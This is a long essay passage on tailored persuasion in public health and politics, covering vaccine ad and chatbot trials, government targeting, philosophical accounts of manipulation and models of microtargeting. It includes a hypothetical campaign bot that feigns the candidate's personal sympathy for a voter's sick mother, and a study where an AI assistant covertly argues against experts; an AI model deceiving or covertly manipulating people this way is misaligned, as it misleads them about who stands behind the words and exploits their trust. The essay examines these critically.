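Many of the same researchers then tried to raise vaccination rates in the same way. In *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*, Ho, Breza and colleagues describe showing videos by clinicians in randomly chosen areas of the United States and France in the winter of 2021–22, reaching more than 29 million people. They found no effect on vaccinations. For the videos that addressed viewers directly, they could rule out an increase of more than about 0.13 percentage points in American counties' vaccination rates. Other versions asked viewers to spread the word among friends, but these also failed, and only five Americans and two people in France signed up as "vaccine ambassadors".

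Ho and colleagues think that by then most people had made up their minds. That would explain why advertisements could help in early 2021, when many people still didn't know where to go, but fail a year later. It also makes $5.68 a poor guide to the cost of a campaign once few people are undecided. In Nigeria, *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination* reports a similar gap between opinion and action. Hesitancy fell and social approval of vaccination rose, but the increase in vaccination itself was not statistically significant.

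Hardly any of this research tests tailoring. Breza and colleagues used one script at Thanksgiving and slight variations on another at Christmas, and chose recipients only by where they lived. Their result is good evidence that a cheap, mostly generic message can work when it comes from people the public trusts. The experiments that Athey and colleagues collected compared an advertisement with no advertisement, so they can't show whether one tailored to a particular group would have done better than one for everybody.

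The Mexican campaigns come closest to comparing tailored messages with general ones. Four addressed all adults, and one addressed women aged 18 to 44 in four cities. Recall of the advertisement was 11.6 percentage points higher among these women than in the control group, while the other campaigns' results ranged from a fall of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.8. Belief that the vaccine was safe also rose most in the women's campaign, by 2.4 points, but nobody measured whether more of the women got vaccinated. Muñoz Cordero and colleagues take these results as evidence that segmenting the audience works. But repetition might explain the whole difference, because the women saw the advertisement 7.7 times each on average, compared with about twice for everybody else. The association also spent roughly ten times as much per person on them as in its first campaign.

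### Vaccine chatbots and ordinary leaflets

A chatbot can respond to the particular reason a parent gives for hesitating, which an advertisement cannot do. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who weren't sure. About a week before the conversation, they asked parents their reasons for hesitating, and they gave each parent's main reason to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o.

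Some parents talked to the chatbot and others read their own government's standard material, a text of around 600 words, each for at least three minutes. A control group received nothing. The trial is informative because it includes the government material, whereas many earlier studies had compared chatbots only with no message or a very weak one.

The leaflet did at least as well as the chatbots. Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year, and the gains were expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary between people. The leaflet raised the average rating by 0.53 standard deviations, the chatbot in its usual style by 0.48, and a chatbot using short, informal messages by 0.33. After 45 days, neither chatbot group differed from the control group, while a modest effect of the leaflet remained. Neither the leaflet nor the chatbots raised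 the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated. Parents assigned to a chatbot also dropped out more often. Of these 648 parents, 72 started that part of the study without answering the main question, compared with 9 of the 325 who had the leaflet.

Hou's trial in China had a better result. The researchers randomly divided 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province into two groups, and 2,671 parents of girls completed the trial. Parents in half the classes could use a chatbot for two weeks, while the rest received the local authorities' usual promotion of the vaccine. In the chatbot group, 7.1 per cent of parents had booked or received a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8 per cent in the other group. That is one more booking or vaccination for about every 19 parents offered the chatbot. In rural areas the rate was nearly nine times as high with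 the chatbot as without it, but that estimate is very uncertain because the numbers were small.

Most of these were bookings. By the end of the two weeks, only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine. The trial was too short to show how many of the others kept their appointments.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Almost three-quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate their daughters before they saw the chatbot, and their willingness did not rise compared with the control group's. But 49 per cent talked to a health professional about the vaccine, against 18 per cent without the chatbot. The chatbot probably helped willing parents to sort out eligibility, price and booking. The parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial started out at 27 on a scale of 0 to 100, so that chatbot had to change their minds. Hou and colleagues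 gave their control group no new material, so their trial can't show whether a good leaflet with a booking number would have worked as well.

Language models do better in studies that ask people to rate messages. According to the review *Vaccine communication*, Karinshak and colleagues found that people rated pro-vaccine messages from GPT-3, an early language model, above those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, after researchers had picked out the better GPT-3 messages. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, Xia, Song and Zhu (2025) found that, among 60 participants, GPT-4's messages did better on side effects and stigma, while human messages did better on some other topics. Ratings like these are easy to collect, but a good first impression can fade quickly, as it did among the parents in Sehgal's trial.

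The public-interest evidence therefore supports part of the supporters' case. Cheap messages can inform very large numbers of people, and a chatbot can help those who already want to act. Supporters also claim that fitting a message to the reader makes it more persuasive. One of two small donation experiments supports this claim, but a vaccine trial counts against it, and experiments on political messages have mostly found little or no gain.

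### Government campaigns in Britain

If a tailored message prevents fires or cancers, some people would say it needs no further justification. British public bodies have acted on something like this view for years. In *Influence Government* (2022), Collier, Flynn and colleagues describe how departments and police forces combine behavioural science with advertising platforms' data to change what particular groups do. In one example, a Home Office campaign gave fire-safety advice to people who had bought candles. In another, the National Crime Agency used Google advertisements to warn young people who searched for "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee, that using them is a crime.

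Although hardly anyone opposes fire safety, Collier and his colleagues worry about the method, which lets the state select people by what they buy or search for, watch how they respond and adjust the next message. Citizens may not know that the state has singled them out, and those it treats as likely offenders may resent it if they find out. Members of Parliament and journalists outside the chosen group may never see the advertisement, so they have little chance to question it. The researchers want public debate and clearer oversight.

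Some evidence supports the crime agency's campaign. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) tracked denial-of-service attacks over several years. While the advertisements ran, attacks on British targets stopped increasing, but attacks on American targets continued to rise. This was not a randomised trial, and something else that changed in Britain at the time may explain the difference. Still, the likely alternatives were to arrest teenagers later or to do nothing, and a warning is gentler than an arrest. A generic message to every teenager in the country would also have advertised booters, so narrow targeting did less harm in this case.

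Another common reply is that companies already use these tools to sell gambling, alcohol and fast food, so a health department that refuses them leaves the audience to those companies. This is a good reason for public bodies to advertise online, but a poor one for copying every method the companies use. People can ignore a company more easily than a state that also taxes and polices them, and a state can be expected to meet a higher standard than these companies.

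Thaler and Sunstein (2008), whose book *Nudge* inspired much government use of behavioural science, offer a test that both sides could accept. They argue that a government should not use a method it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. The candle campaign probably passes, because a minister could explain on television who received the advice and why, and most people who had bought candles wouldn't mind. The test would exclude a campaign that works only as long as its targets don't know why they were chosen.

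### The European Commission's advertisements on X

The purpose can also be in dispute. In September 2023 the European Commission paid for advertisements on X in support of its proposal for a law against online child sexual abuse. Under the proposal, authorities could order messaging services to scan users' messages for abuse material. Critics said this would end private communication. Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, found that the Commission had aimed the advertisements at the Netherlands and a handful of other countries whose governments had not agreed to the proposal, and described the campaign in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*.

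The Commission's settings also excluded users whom X associated with terms such as Brexit, Marine Le Pen, Alternative für Deutschland and Christianity. The privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a Dutch user. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, decided that the Commission had processed data about political opinions without a valid legal basis. The supervisor reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it.

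The Commission argued in its defence that informing people about its proposals is part of its public task. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, called such advertising standard practice. This defence has some merit. Governments have to argue for the laws they propose, technology companies and campaign groups were spending money to oppose this one, and few aims are more serious than protecting children from abuse.

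None of that explains why the Commission excluded some users. To inform the public about a proposal, it could have shown the same advertisement to every adult user in the Netherlands. Sorting them by political interests suggests that it wanted to persuade those who seemed easiest to persuade. This differs from telling people how to light a candle safely, because the governments of the people it was trying to persuade had to vote on the law. A public body that chooses which citizens hear its side of an open political question partly chooses the public opinion it will later have to answer to.

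People running a health campaign can also be tempted to leave some groups out, though for kinder reasons. After the Thanksgiving videos drew a few very hostile political comments, Breza and colleagues removed 60 rural counties with strong support for Donald Trump from the Christmas campaign because they feared the videos would backfire there. They used public election results for whole counties rather than guesses about individuals, and published their decision and reasons. When they checked the Thanksgiving data, they found no significant difference between the videos' effect in those counties and elsewhere. The exclusion left people in those counties with no chance of receiving advice that seems to have reduced infections.

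## The objection that tailored persuasion manipulates people

Supporters of tailored messages mostly point to results, such as a parent booking a vaccination. Many critics object to the method, arguing that a campaign can manipulate people by building messages around their traits, even if the messages are true and the cause is good.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea that manipulation is a way of getting people to do something they were not at first inclined to do. An honest argument can do that too, and philosophers disagree about what else makes something manipulation. The same text message can therefore be manipulative on one account and acceptable on another.

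### Three texts to one voter

Suppose Ruth, who is 58, lives near a hospital whose emergency department will close in the spring. A candidate for the state legislature opposes the closure, and the campaign sends Ruth three texts.

One campaign text gives a woman the correct closing date and the candidate's promise to fight the closure. The campaign sent it to her because of her address.

Ruth received another version of the message, about whether an ambulance would reach her in time if she had a heart attack that night. She got it because a data firm's model had scored her as anxious. Her calmer neighbours got a version about jobs at the hospital.

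Ruth replies that her mother is a patient there. A bot answers in the name of the candidate, who has never heard of Ruth or her mother: "I'm so sorry about your mother. I lie awake worrying about families like yours."

### Hidden influence, bad reasoning and pressure

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The people affected are unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it, and the manipulator intends it to stay hidden. Manipulators usually work by finding a person's weak points, and close targeting makes manipulation more worrying, but only the hiddenness is essential. A person who knows that somebody is trying to influence her can weigh that fact along with everything else.

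In one example from Susser and colleagues, a person loves martinis but agrees that they should not drink tonight. Friends secretly arrange for this person to see articles about the calories in alcohol. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even if the articles are accurate and staying sober is a good decision. They distinguish it from temptation, as when friends openly parade martinis in front of the same person.

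Other philosophers define manipulation by what it does to a person's reasoning. This approach works better if manipulation means making people reason worse, by giving them false beliefs, emotions that do not fit the situation, or bad reasons disguised as good ones. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that the simplest version, that manipulation bypasses reason altogether, fails because hardly any real tactic does that. A definition that covers every non-rational influence would condemn graphic warnings about texting while driving, and even dressing up for a job interview.

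A third group of philosophers explains manipulation as a form of pressure. Nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail make refusal unpleasant but not impossible. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, so these tactics are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues respond that someone who sees the pressure and gives in has been coerced or moved by a bad reason, rather than manipulated. Many other philosophers count such tactics as manipulation.

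The table applies the three accounts to Ruth's texts.

| Is it manipulation? | Fact about the hospital | Fear appeal | Bot's sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless Ruth knows why she got it | Yes, unless she knows a bot wrote it |
| Worse reasoning | No, unless it leaves out something important | Only if it makes her more afraid than the danger warrants | Yes, if she believes the candidate is worrying about her family |
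| Pressure | No | Not if she gets it once | Only if it makes her feel she owes the candidate a vote |

All three accounts allow the campaign to tell Ruth the fact about the hospital, with conditions. The message would mislead her if it left out that the candidate had voted for the budget that caused the closure. True statements from public bodies can also raise doubts. Minnesota once told residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping that the rest would follow. Susser and colleagues think this was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because people may not have seen its purpose.

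The accounts differ most over the fear appeal. Susser and colleagues would probably judge it as they judged Cambridge Analytica, whose co-founder Christopher Wylie said it targeted people's "inner demons". People who saw the firm's advertisements had little reason to know it had tailored the messages to their personalities. By contrast, frightening pictures on cigarette packets are the same for everybody, and smokers can roughly tell why they are there.

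If manipulation means making people reason worse, whether the text manipulates Ruth depends on how much time the closure adds to the ambulance journey. If it adds 20 minutes, she has good reason to be afraid, and the text may help her see what is at stake. If it adds two minutes, the campaign is counting on an anxious reader not to ask how long the delay would be. The campaign could add a line disclosing that it chose her because she seems to worry, but the warning would still exaggerate the danger.

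Even an accurate warning is open to objection, because the campaign chose Ruth for her anxiety rather than her risk. On Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, people manipulate when they influence others without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. The campaign uses anxiety scores to reach the people most likely to react, when it could reach those with most reason to worry by sending the warning to people who live furthest from the next hospital.

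The bot's sympathy is the hardest of the three to defend. Ruth may come to believe that the candidate has been thinking about her family, which is false. A label saying that a bot wrote the text would mostly correct that belief, but it would not make the sentence about lying awake true. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that democratic persuaders should not appeal to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. The candidate may care about the hospital, but nobody on the campaign felt what the text expresses. If the bot later reminds Ruth of her mother and writes that the candidate is counting on her, it also pressures her, and a label would do little to reduce that pressure.

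### Whose decision is it?

Manipulation is usually considered wrong because it undermines autonomy, roughly people's ability to act for reasons they recognise as their own. Susser and colleagues think the harm lies in how a person reaches a decision, whatever the decision is. On their view, the campaign could wrong Ruth even if she would have voted for the candidate anyway. They cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might choose better. They also think manipulation is worse in politics than in shopping, because elections are supposed to reflect what citizens have decided for themselves.

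Sarah Buss, another philosopher, doubts that the wrongness of manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that people who value their autonomy would not reject all manipulation, since romance involves a good deal of it. One reply is that false beliefs leave people free to choose but less able to get what they want. For example, if Ruth wants the hospital to stay open and an exaggerated warning leads her to back a candidate with no power over it, her choice is free but does not serve her aim.

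Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems justified, and a health department might defend frightening anxious smokers in the same way. On a common view, though, manipulation is still a reason to choose an honest method if one is available. The department would therefore have to show that plain information would work less well. In Sehgal and colleagues' vaccine trial, an ordinary leaflet did at least as well as a chatbot that had information about each parent's main worry.

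### The privacy objection

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls provocative. Privacy could be one such right, and an objection based on privacy does not depend on whether a message works. Even if Ruth ignored all three texts and voted for the other candidate, the campaign would still hold an anxiety score that she never agreed to, probably does not know about, and has no chance to correct if it is wrong.

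Bon, Dommett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Certain Types of Microtargeting More Acceptable?* that campaigns can buy inferred traits of this kind without the voter's knowledge or consent. The data can also come from someone other than the voter. A few hundred thousand people took the personality quiz that supplied Cambridge Analytica, but the quiz app could also reach their friends' accounts, so the firm may have obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Similarly, Ruth's mother has told the campaign nothing, but it now has a record that she is in hospital.

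Texting bots make the problem worse because voters supply personal details themselves, which the campaign can keep. The legal scholar Ryan Calo uses the term "disclosure ratcheting" for nudging people to reveal more than they intended and then using what they reveal to nudge them more effectively. A bot that responds warmly when a voter mentions a sick mother could have this effect even if nobody on the campaign planned it.

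Agreeing to a conversation is different from agreeing to a permanent record, as with the man who told the bus campaign about his wife's licence. Campaigns might answer that canvassers have always taken notes, and that Ruth chose to mention her mother, but many people seem to draw this kind of distinction. *Americans Roundly Reject Tailored Political Advertising* (Turow, Delli Carpini and colleagues, 2012) reports a telephone survey of 1,503 American internet users. In the survey, 51 per cent agreed that a campaign could text them if they had given it their mobile number, but only 5 per cent agreed if they had merely registered their name on the candidate's website and the campaign had found the number itself.

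Asking permission would meet much of this objection. In the same survey, 91 per cent said it was not all right for a candidate's website to sell the information they gave it. When the interviewers added that the site would ask their permission each time, 38 per cent still objected.

### Do the usual replies still work for a machine?

Defenders of tailoring often reply that good speakers have always suited their words to their listeners. In 1892 James Clarkson, who chaired the Republican National Committee, boasted of lists of voters' ages and occupations that let the party write to each man about public questions in terms of his own interests. A canvasser who talked about farm subsidies to a voter concerned about her local hospital would waste her time.

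This is a good defence of choosing a relevant subject, but not of exploiting a weakness. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how officials or companies present a choice, similarly argue that every choice has to be presented somehow. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

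The reply is weaker still when the message comes from a machine, which has no convictions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that when a human campaigner contacts a voter, the voter can take it as a sign of real commitment and can hold the campaigner to account for what they say. A language model could write just as warmly for the other side. But speechwriters and paid callers may not believe what they write or say either, so a lack of conviction cannot be the whole problem. It matters more whether somebody stands behind the words. If the bot keeps to positions the candidate has taken, voters can hold the candidate to them, but nobody can stand behind the claim to have lain awake.

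A stronger reply is that tailoring can give people better reasons. The fact about the hospital gives Ruth a better reason to vote than a slogan about change would. A machine may do this better than a person, because she can ask it 15 questions at midnight without annoying anyone. Endless patience is not manipulative in itself, at least while she can end the conversation and the campaign leaves her alone afterwards. Somebody who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop is a nuisance, but most philosophers would distinguish that from manipulation.

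The problem is how the campaign chooses its reasons. If it tests many versions of a message and keeps whichever wins the most support, it will choose a bad reason over a good one whenever the bad one persuades more people. Claudia Mills regards this as typical of manipulators, who treat reasons as a means of getting the response they want. Automated testing can produce a message that frightens anxious people without anyone deciding to frighten them, because the software can find it by trial and error.

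Philosophers disagree about whether that is manipulation. Susser and colleagues require an intention to hide the influence, so an effect that nobody intended might not count. Others say such software manipulates only in a looser sense. On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative if it operates without concern for whether it gives people good reasons. Klenk's test seems better for campaigns, because a test based on intention would let them avoid blame by not looking at what their software had chosen.

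The remaining reply is that adults can discount advocacy. Ruth knows that candidates want votes, and even Susser and colleagues accept that people need only a rough idea of how an influence works. Many people have such an idea, and in Turow and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent thought that candidates had bought data about voters and used it to send different advertisements to neighbours. But even with this general knowledge, Ruth does not know which text the campaign chose because of her anxiety, so she does not know which to distrust most. She and the campaign can both reread the texts, but only the campaign has her scores and the results of thousands of other conversations.

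*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people discount attempts to persuade them by much. The study asked 407 people to decide on a flood-defence budget for a fictional city. They read an assessment by experts, made a choice, and then talked to an AI assistant instructed to argue against the experts. Most of those who had first approved the experts' budget then rejected it, whether or not the assistant was warm or tailored its explanations.

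Persuasion is harder in politics, because voters often already have views and these participants had none. The assistant was also presented to participants as a chatbot familiar with the project, with no hint that it would argue for one side, and it was instructed not to disagree openly with the experts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about advocates whom people do not recognise than about a text from a named campaign. Adults may well discount advocacy when they can see it, which is a reason to accept the hospital fact but not a bot that poses as the candidate.

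### What people say they accept

Surveys show which practices people resent, but they cannot settle whether a message is manipulative, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Turow and colleagues asked whether people wanted websites "to show you political ads that are tailored to your interests", and 86 per cent did not. Fewer rejected tailored advertisements for products (61 per cent) or tailored discounts (46 per cent). The question about political advertisements did not separate dislike of tailoring from dislike of the advertisements themselves, which many people would refuse in any form.

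In a survey by Turow and colleagues, 64 per cent of respondents said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate they favoured if that candidate bought data about people and sent their neighbours different advertisements. 76 per cent would want to know where a campaign got the information behind a relevant advertisement. Turow and colleagues did not treat the first figure as a forecast of how anyone would vote, but both findings suggest that the objection goes beyond annoyance.

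Later surveys found somewhat less opposition. In a 2021 study by Kozyreva and her co-authors, which Bon and colleagues summarise, 61 per cent of people in Germany and Britain thought personalised political advertising unacceptable, compared with 51 per cent in the United States. Each country's sample had just over 1,000 people.

Bon and colleagues used surveys from the 2020 American election and the 2021 German and Dutch elections to ask how acceptable it was for campaigners "to use these different types of personal information" to target their messages. The percentages below combine "fairly" and "very" acceptable answers and leave out people who answered "don't know".

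| Type of data | United States (3,956 people asked) | Germany (4,920 people asked) |
|---|---|---|
| Political views | 78 | 71 |
| Age | 66 | 65 |
| Personality profile | 50 | 44 |
| Sexual orientation | 39 | 27 |

In the Netherlands, majorities also accepted the use of age and political views, but only 29 per cent accepted the use of personality profiles. The Dutch figures are less comparable because the survey asked respondents only about the types of data they had already said campaigns use.

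People can find a practice acceptable without wanting it for themselves, so these results may be consistent with the finding that 86 per cent did not want tailored political advertisements. Acceptance also varies with the type of data. Most people accept a campaign that uses their age, but opinion is divided on personality profiles, which would include Ruth's anxiety score. Black and Hispanic Americans and Germans with a migrant background were generally more accepting than others of the use of most types of data. Bon and colleagues suggest that some of them may have found targeted contact helpful, which is a reason not to assume that minorities want protection from all targeting.

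The newest evidence comes from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain a description of a campaign's approach on an issue they considered highly important. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether people would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable than the human campaigner and more of a threat to their autonomy, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. Using a chatbot had no similarly consistent effect on their willingness to take part.

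People also rated a campaign lower when it openly said it aimed to persuade than when it offered information. Yet if manipulation is hidden influence, a campaign that admits this aim is behaving better than one that conceals it. People are therefore hostile to persuasive bots partly because they dislike persuasion, whether it comes from a bot or a person.

The researchers told every participant when they would be dealing with AI, so the experiment does not show how people react when they are unsure. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes got five political texts a day, told Javaid that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good or personalised information, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that".

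## The objection that tailored persuasion harms public debate and ignores some voters

Even if none of the texts about the hospital manipulated Ruth, other people in her district could still object to them, because an election result binds everyone, including voters who never saw the messages that helped decide it.

### Promises that opponents cannot see

When a candidate makes a claim on television, opponents can answer it and journalists can check it, but they can't do either with a text to Ruth unless she shows it to them. If the candidate who promises to fight the closure also voted for the budget that caused it, the opponent is the person most likely to point this out but doesn't know what Ruth has read.

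Private messages also let a candidate promise different things to different people. *Online Political Microtargeting* gives the mild example of a party that offers family aid to families and student benefits to students. Both promises may be sincere, but the budget may not cover both, and a voter who hears only one has no reason to add up their combined cost.

Contradictory promises are worse. Suppose a candidate tells villagers that she will block a wind farm and tells environmentalists in the nearby town that she will approve it. She wins with 55 per cent of the vote, 30 points from people who heard the first promise and 25 from people who heard the second. Winners usually claim a mandate, meaning the authority to do what they promised because a majority voted for it. She has no mandate on the wind farm because neither promise won a majority, and whatever she decides will break her promise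 to many of the people who elected her.

Few voters support everything in any winner's manifesto, so every mandate is partly fictional. But anyone can read a manifesto before voting and decide whether the good promises outweigh the bad ones.

A candidate can get a similar result without telling a single lie, as Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, shows with a mathematical model. Suppose one group of voters wants local taxes two points lower and another wants them four points higher. A challenger needs both groups to beat an incumbent who would leave taxes alone. As far as voters know, the challenger's plan could be anything from a 10-point cut to a 10-point rise, with every value equally likely. (Titova uses an abstract scale from −1 to 1, and these tax figures are ten times as large.)

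The challenger cannot win by sending everyone the same message, because any description that makes the plan sound better than the status quo to one group makes it sound worse to the other. With private messages, the challenger can tell the first group that the plan lies between a 4-point cut and a 2-point rise, and the second group that it lies between a 4-point cut and an 8-point rise. Voters in the model judge a plan by the square of its distance from what they want, and by that measure each message is just attractive enough to win over its group. Both messages are true if the plan lies in the first range, which covers 6 of the 20 possible points, so the challenger's chance of winning rises from zero to 30 per cent. Yet every plan in that range, except no change, is worse than the status quo for at least one of the groups that voted for it.

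The result depends on several assumptions. If the two groups compare messages, the challenger's advantage disappears. It also disappears if both candidates can target equally well, because voters then learn everything. The result also assumes that people vote to express support for a plan. A voter who cared only about the outcome would notice that her vote matters only if the other group has also said yes, which is a bad sign about the plan. If both groups reason this way, the challenger's chance returns to zero.

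Targeting could inform voters better than public campaigning does. In Schipper and Woo's model, from *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning* (2019), candidates can be vague but cannot lie, and voters draw conclusions from silence. If a candidate's targeted messages to a villager who hates wind farms never mention them, the villager can guess that the candidate supports them. In a public campaign, the candidate might be silent only to avoid offending somebody else. Schipper and Woo warn that the result may fail if candidates face no real competition or voters are not used to reasoning this way, and the second condition seems likely to apply to many real voters.

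The conclusion changes again in *Microtargeting, voters' unawareness, and democracy* (van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, 2024), where senders can lie. A moderate interest group wants moderate voters to know the truth. If it has to send everyone the same message, committed partisans learn the truth too. Once it can target messages, it has a reason to mislead the partisans, so they stop believing anything it sends them. Targeting makes voters worse off in this model, but it can change who wins only if voters also don't know who sent the message.

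Together, the models suggest that private promises are most dangerous when one side has much better data than the other, and when voters don't know who is writing to them or don't ask what they haven't been told.

### How voters react to appeals meant for others

Campaigners can reply that politics has never been fully public. Canvassers talk to voters in private, and radio stations and mailing lists have always had particular audiences. In 1960 John F. Kennedy's campaign gave African American churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights. In 2004 George W. Bush's campaign wrote to evangelical Christian households about his opposition to gay marriage. Research on that year's election found that candidates raised divisive social issues more often in direct mail than in television advertisements.

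On this view, candidates stay fairly consistent because messages leak and anger people they were not meant for. Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, tested part of this in several survey experiments. They found that voters rarely preferred an appeal to their own group over a general one, and that voters outside the group penalised the candidate enough to cancel any gain from targeting.

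*When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011), the working paper that preceded the article, describes one such experiment in detail. In October 2010, 2,500 Americans read about a fictional candidate for Congress named Williams. The researchers randomly varied his party (Democrat or Republican) and the group he vowed to work hard for (the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives), which made eight versions. Participants then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100.

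Williams scored near 50 when he promised to work for the middle class, and around 30 in most versions that named a narrower group. The exception was the appeal to religious conservatives, which scored 40.5 for the Republican Williams and 23.4 for the Democratic one. Among born-again Christians, the Republican did significantly better with this appeal than with the one to the middle class, so pandering can work when it comes from the party voters expect it from.

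The evidence on Latinos and union members is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. Each group made up about 7 per cent of the sample, or 175 people, and about a third of all participants were excluded from the analysis because they answered "not sure". That leaves roughly 15 people from each group per version, too few to detect a modest gain from an appeal aimed at them. The estimate of the penalty among people outside the targeted group is based on many more participants.

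The penalty also discourages campaigns with poor data from making narrow appeals, because many will reach the wrong people, while campaigns with good data have a reason to make them and keep them private. Hersh and Schaffner note that targeting may let candidates quietly promise benefits to narrow audiences, which would change how politicians represent the public.

Leaks can also come too late. Facebook gave a British parliamentary committee 1,433 targeted advertisements from Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union, and the public saw them in July 2018, two years after the referendum.

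### Voters whom campaigns skip or discourage

The bus campaign skipped 5,000 likely supporters who almost never vote. This was a sensible use of its money, but if nobody contacts them, they have one less reason to vote. If they miss another election, the voter file records it, and the next campaign's model gives them an even lower turnout score. Critics call this political redlining, after American banks' practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

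Campaigns neglected some voters before they had such data, often more crudely, by skipping whole precincts. Individual records can also lead campaigns to contact people they would otherwise have skipped, such as the young woman in rural Ohio, and voters who are still skipped can follow the public campaign. An interview published by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, lists redlining and a fragmented public sphere among the risks of targeting, but adds that parties typically still use other media alongside it. This is reassuring only as long as parties keep paying for messages that everyone can see.

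A campaign that has reason to ignore its opponents' supporters also has reason to discourage them from voting. If each extra voter from a hostile group reduces its margin by part of a vote on average, each one who stays at home instead improves its margin by the same amount. Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, use a formal model to show that a politician may do best by targeting weak supporters and the opponent's strong supporters, while leaving out people in between.

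During the 2016 American election, some Facebook advertisements told people not to vote, most often by suggesting that a boycott would send politicians the strongest message. Congressional investigators traced many of them to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, which chose audiences by interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "African American history". In a memo on the Russian advertisements, Kim (2018) noted that non-political ones came first and perhaps served to find and recruit an audience. The messages against voting appeared closer to the election.

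Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*, have since estimated the effect of such advertisements. They recruited 10,441 people who resembled the American voting-age population and installed an app that recorded every advertisement each person saw in the six weeks before the election. They then checked state records to see whether each person had voted. None of the sponsors of messages discouraging voting had filed a report with the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance. Barncard reports in *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* that non-white people in closely contested states received four times as many of these messages as their white neighbours.

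In Kim's study, people who saw the messages were 1.9 per cent less likely to vote than people who did not. The study is the best available evidence of who saw the advertisements, because it does not rely on data from Facebook, but it is weaker evidence of their effect. It was not an experiment, and the advertisers looked for people who already distrusted elections, as Kim says of the communities they chose. Such people may have been less likely to vote anyway, in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully account for.

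Two other figures from the study need even more caution. Kim and colleagues put the loss at 4.7 million votes, but that is 1.9 per cent of about 247 million people, which is roughly the country's entire adult population. If the advertisements reached only a tenth of adults, the same effect would mean a loss of about 470,000 votes. The researchers also report that turnout among non-white people in mostly non-white counties of battleground states was 14.2 per cent lower than among white people in mostly white counties elsewhere. These groups differ in many ways besides the advertisements they saw, and turnout among Hispanic and Asian Americans was well below white turnout long before Facebook existed.

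In *Politics in the Facebook Era*, Liberini and colleagues (2020) studied ordinary campaign advertising, using differences in the price of Facebook advertisements to work out how heavily the 2016 campaigns targeted each audience. They found that targeted advertisements lowered turnout among the liberals they were aimed at, and raised turnout and support for Donald Trump among moderates.

Lower turnout does not by itself show that anyone did wrong. A fair attack on a candidate's record can lead some of the candidate's supporters to stay home, and a citizen may sincerely argue for boycotting an election. The Russian campaign is much harder to defend because its sponsors hid who they were, selected people by signs of their race and wanted fewer of them to vote. Those objections would stand even if the campaign had no effect on turnout.

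### Does targeting push parties apart?

Most theories of elections predict that two parties competing for the same voters will move towards the centre. Prummer (2016), in *Spatial Advertisement in Political Campaigns*, explains why better targeting could weaken this tendency. In the paper's model, candidates advertise to different groups of voters through media outlets and adjust their policies to suit the groups they choose. The more precisely they can target, the more polarised their policies tend to become.

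An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A centre-left candidate is considering a tougher policy on landlords, which would gain 10,000 votes on the left and lose 15,000 among moderates if everybody knew about it. If all advertising goes out on one television channel that everybody watches, the candidate loses 5,000 votes overall. If the candidate can advertise the policy on a channel that reaches the whole left but only a third of the moderates, the loss among moderates falls to 5,000, and the policy gains 5,000 votes overall. A rival on the right can make the same calculation, and the two candidates' policies move further apart.

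The example assumes that voters do not pass on what they hear. Prummer found that polarisation can also increase when voters pass on more of it. This could happen if people mostly talk about politics with those who agree with them, so that what they hear spreads on the left without reaching many moderates. If moderates did find out, one might expect the old pull towards the centre to return.

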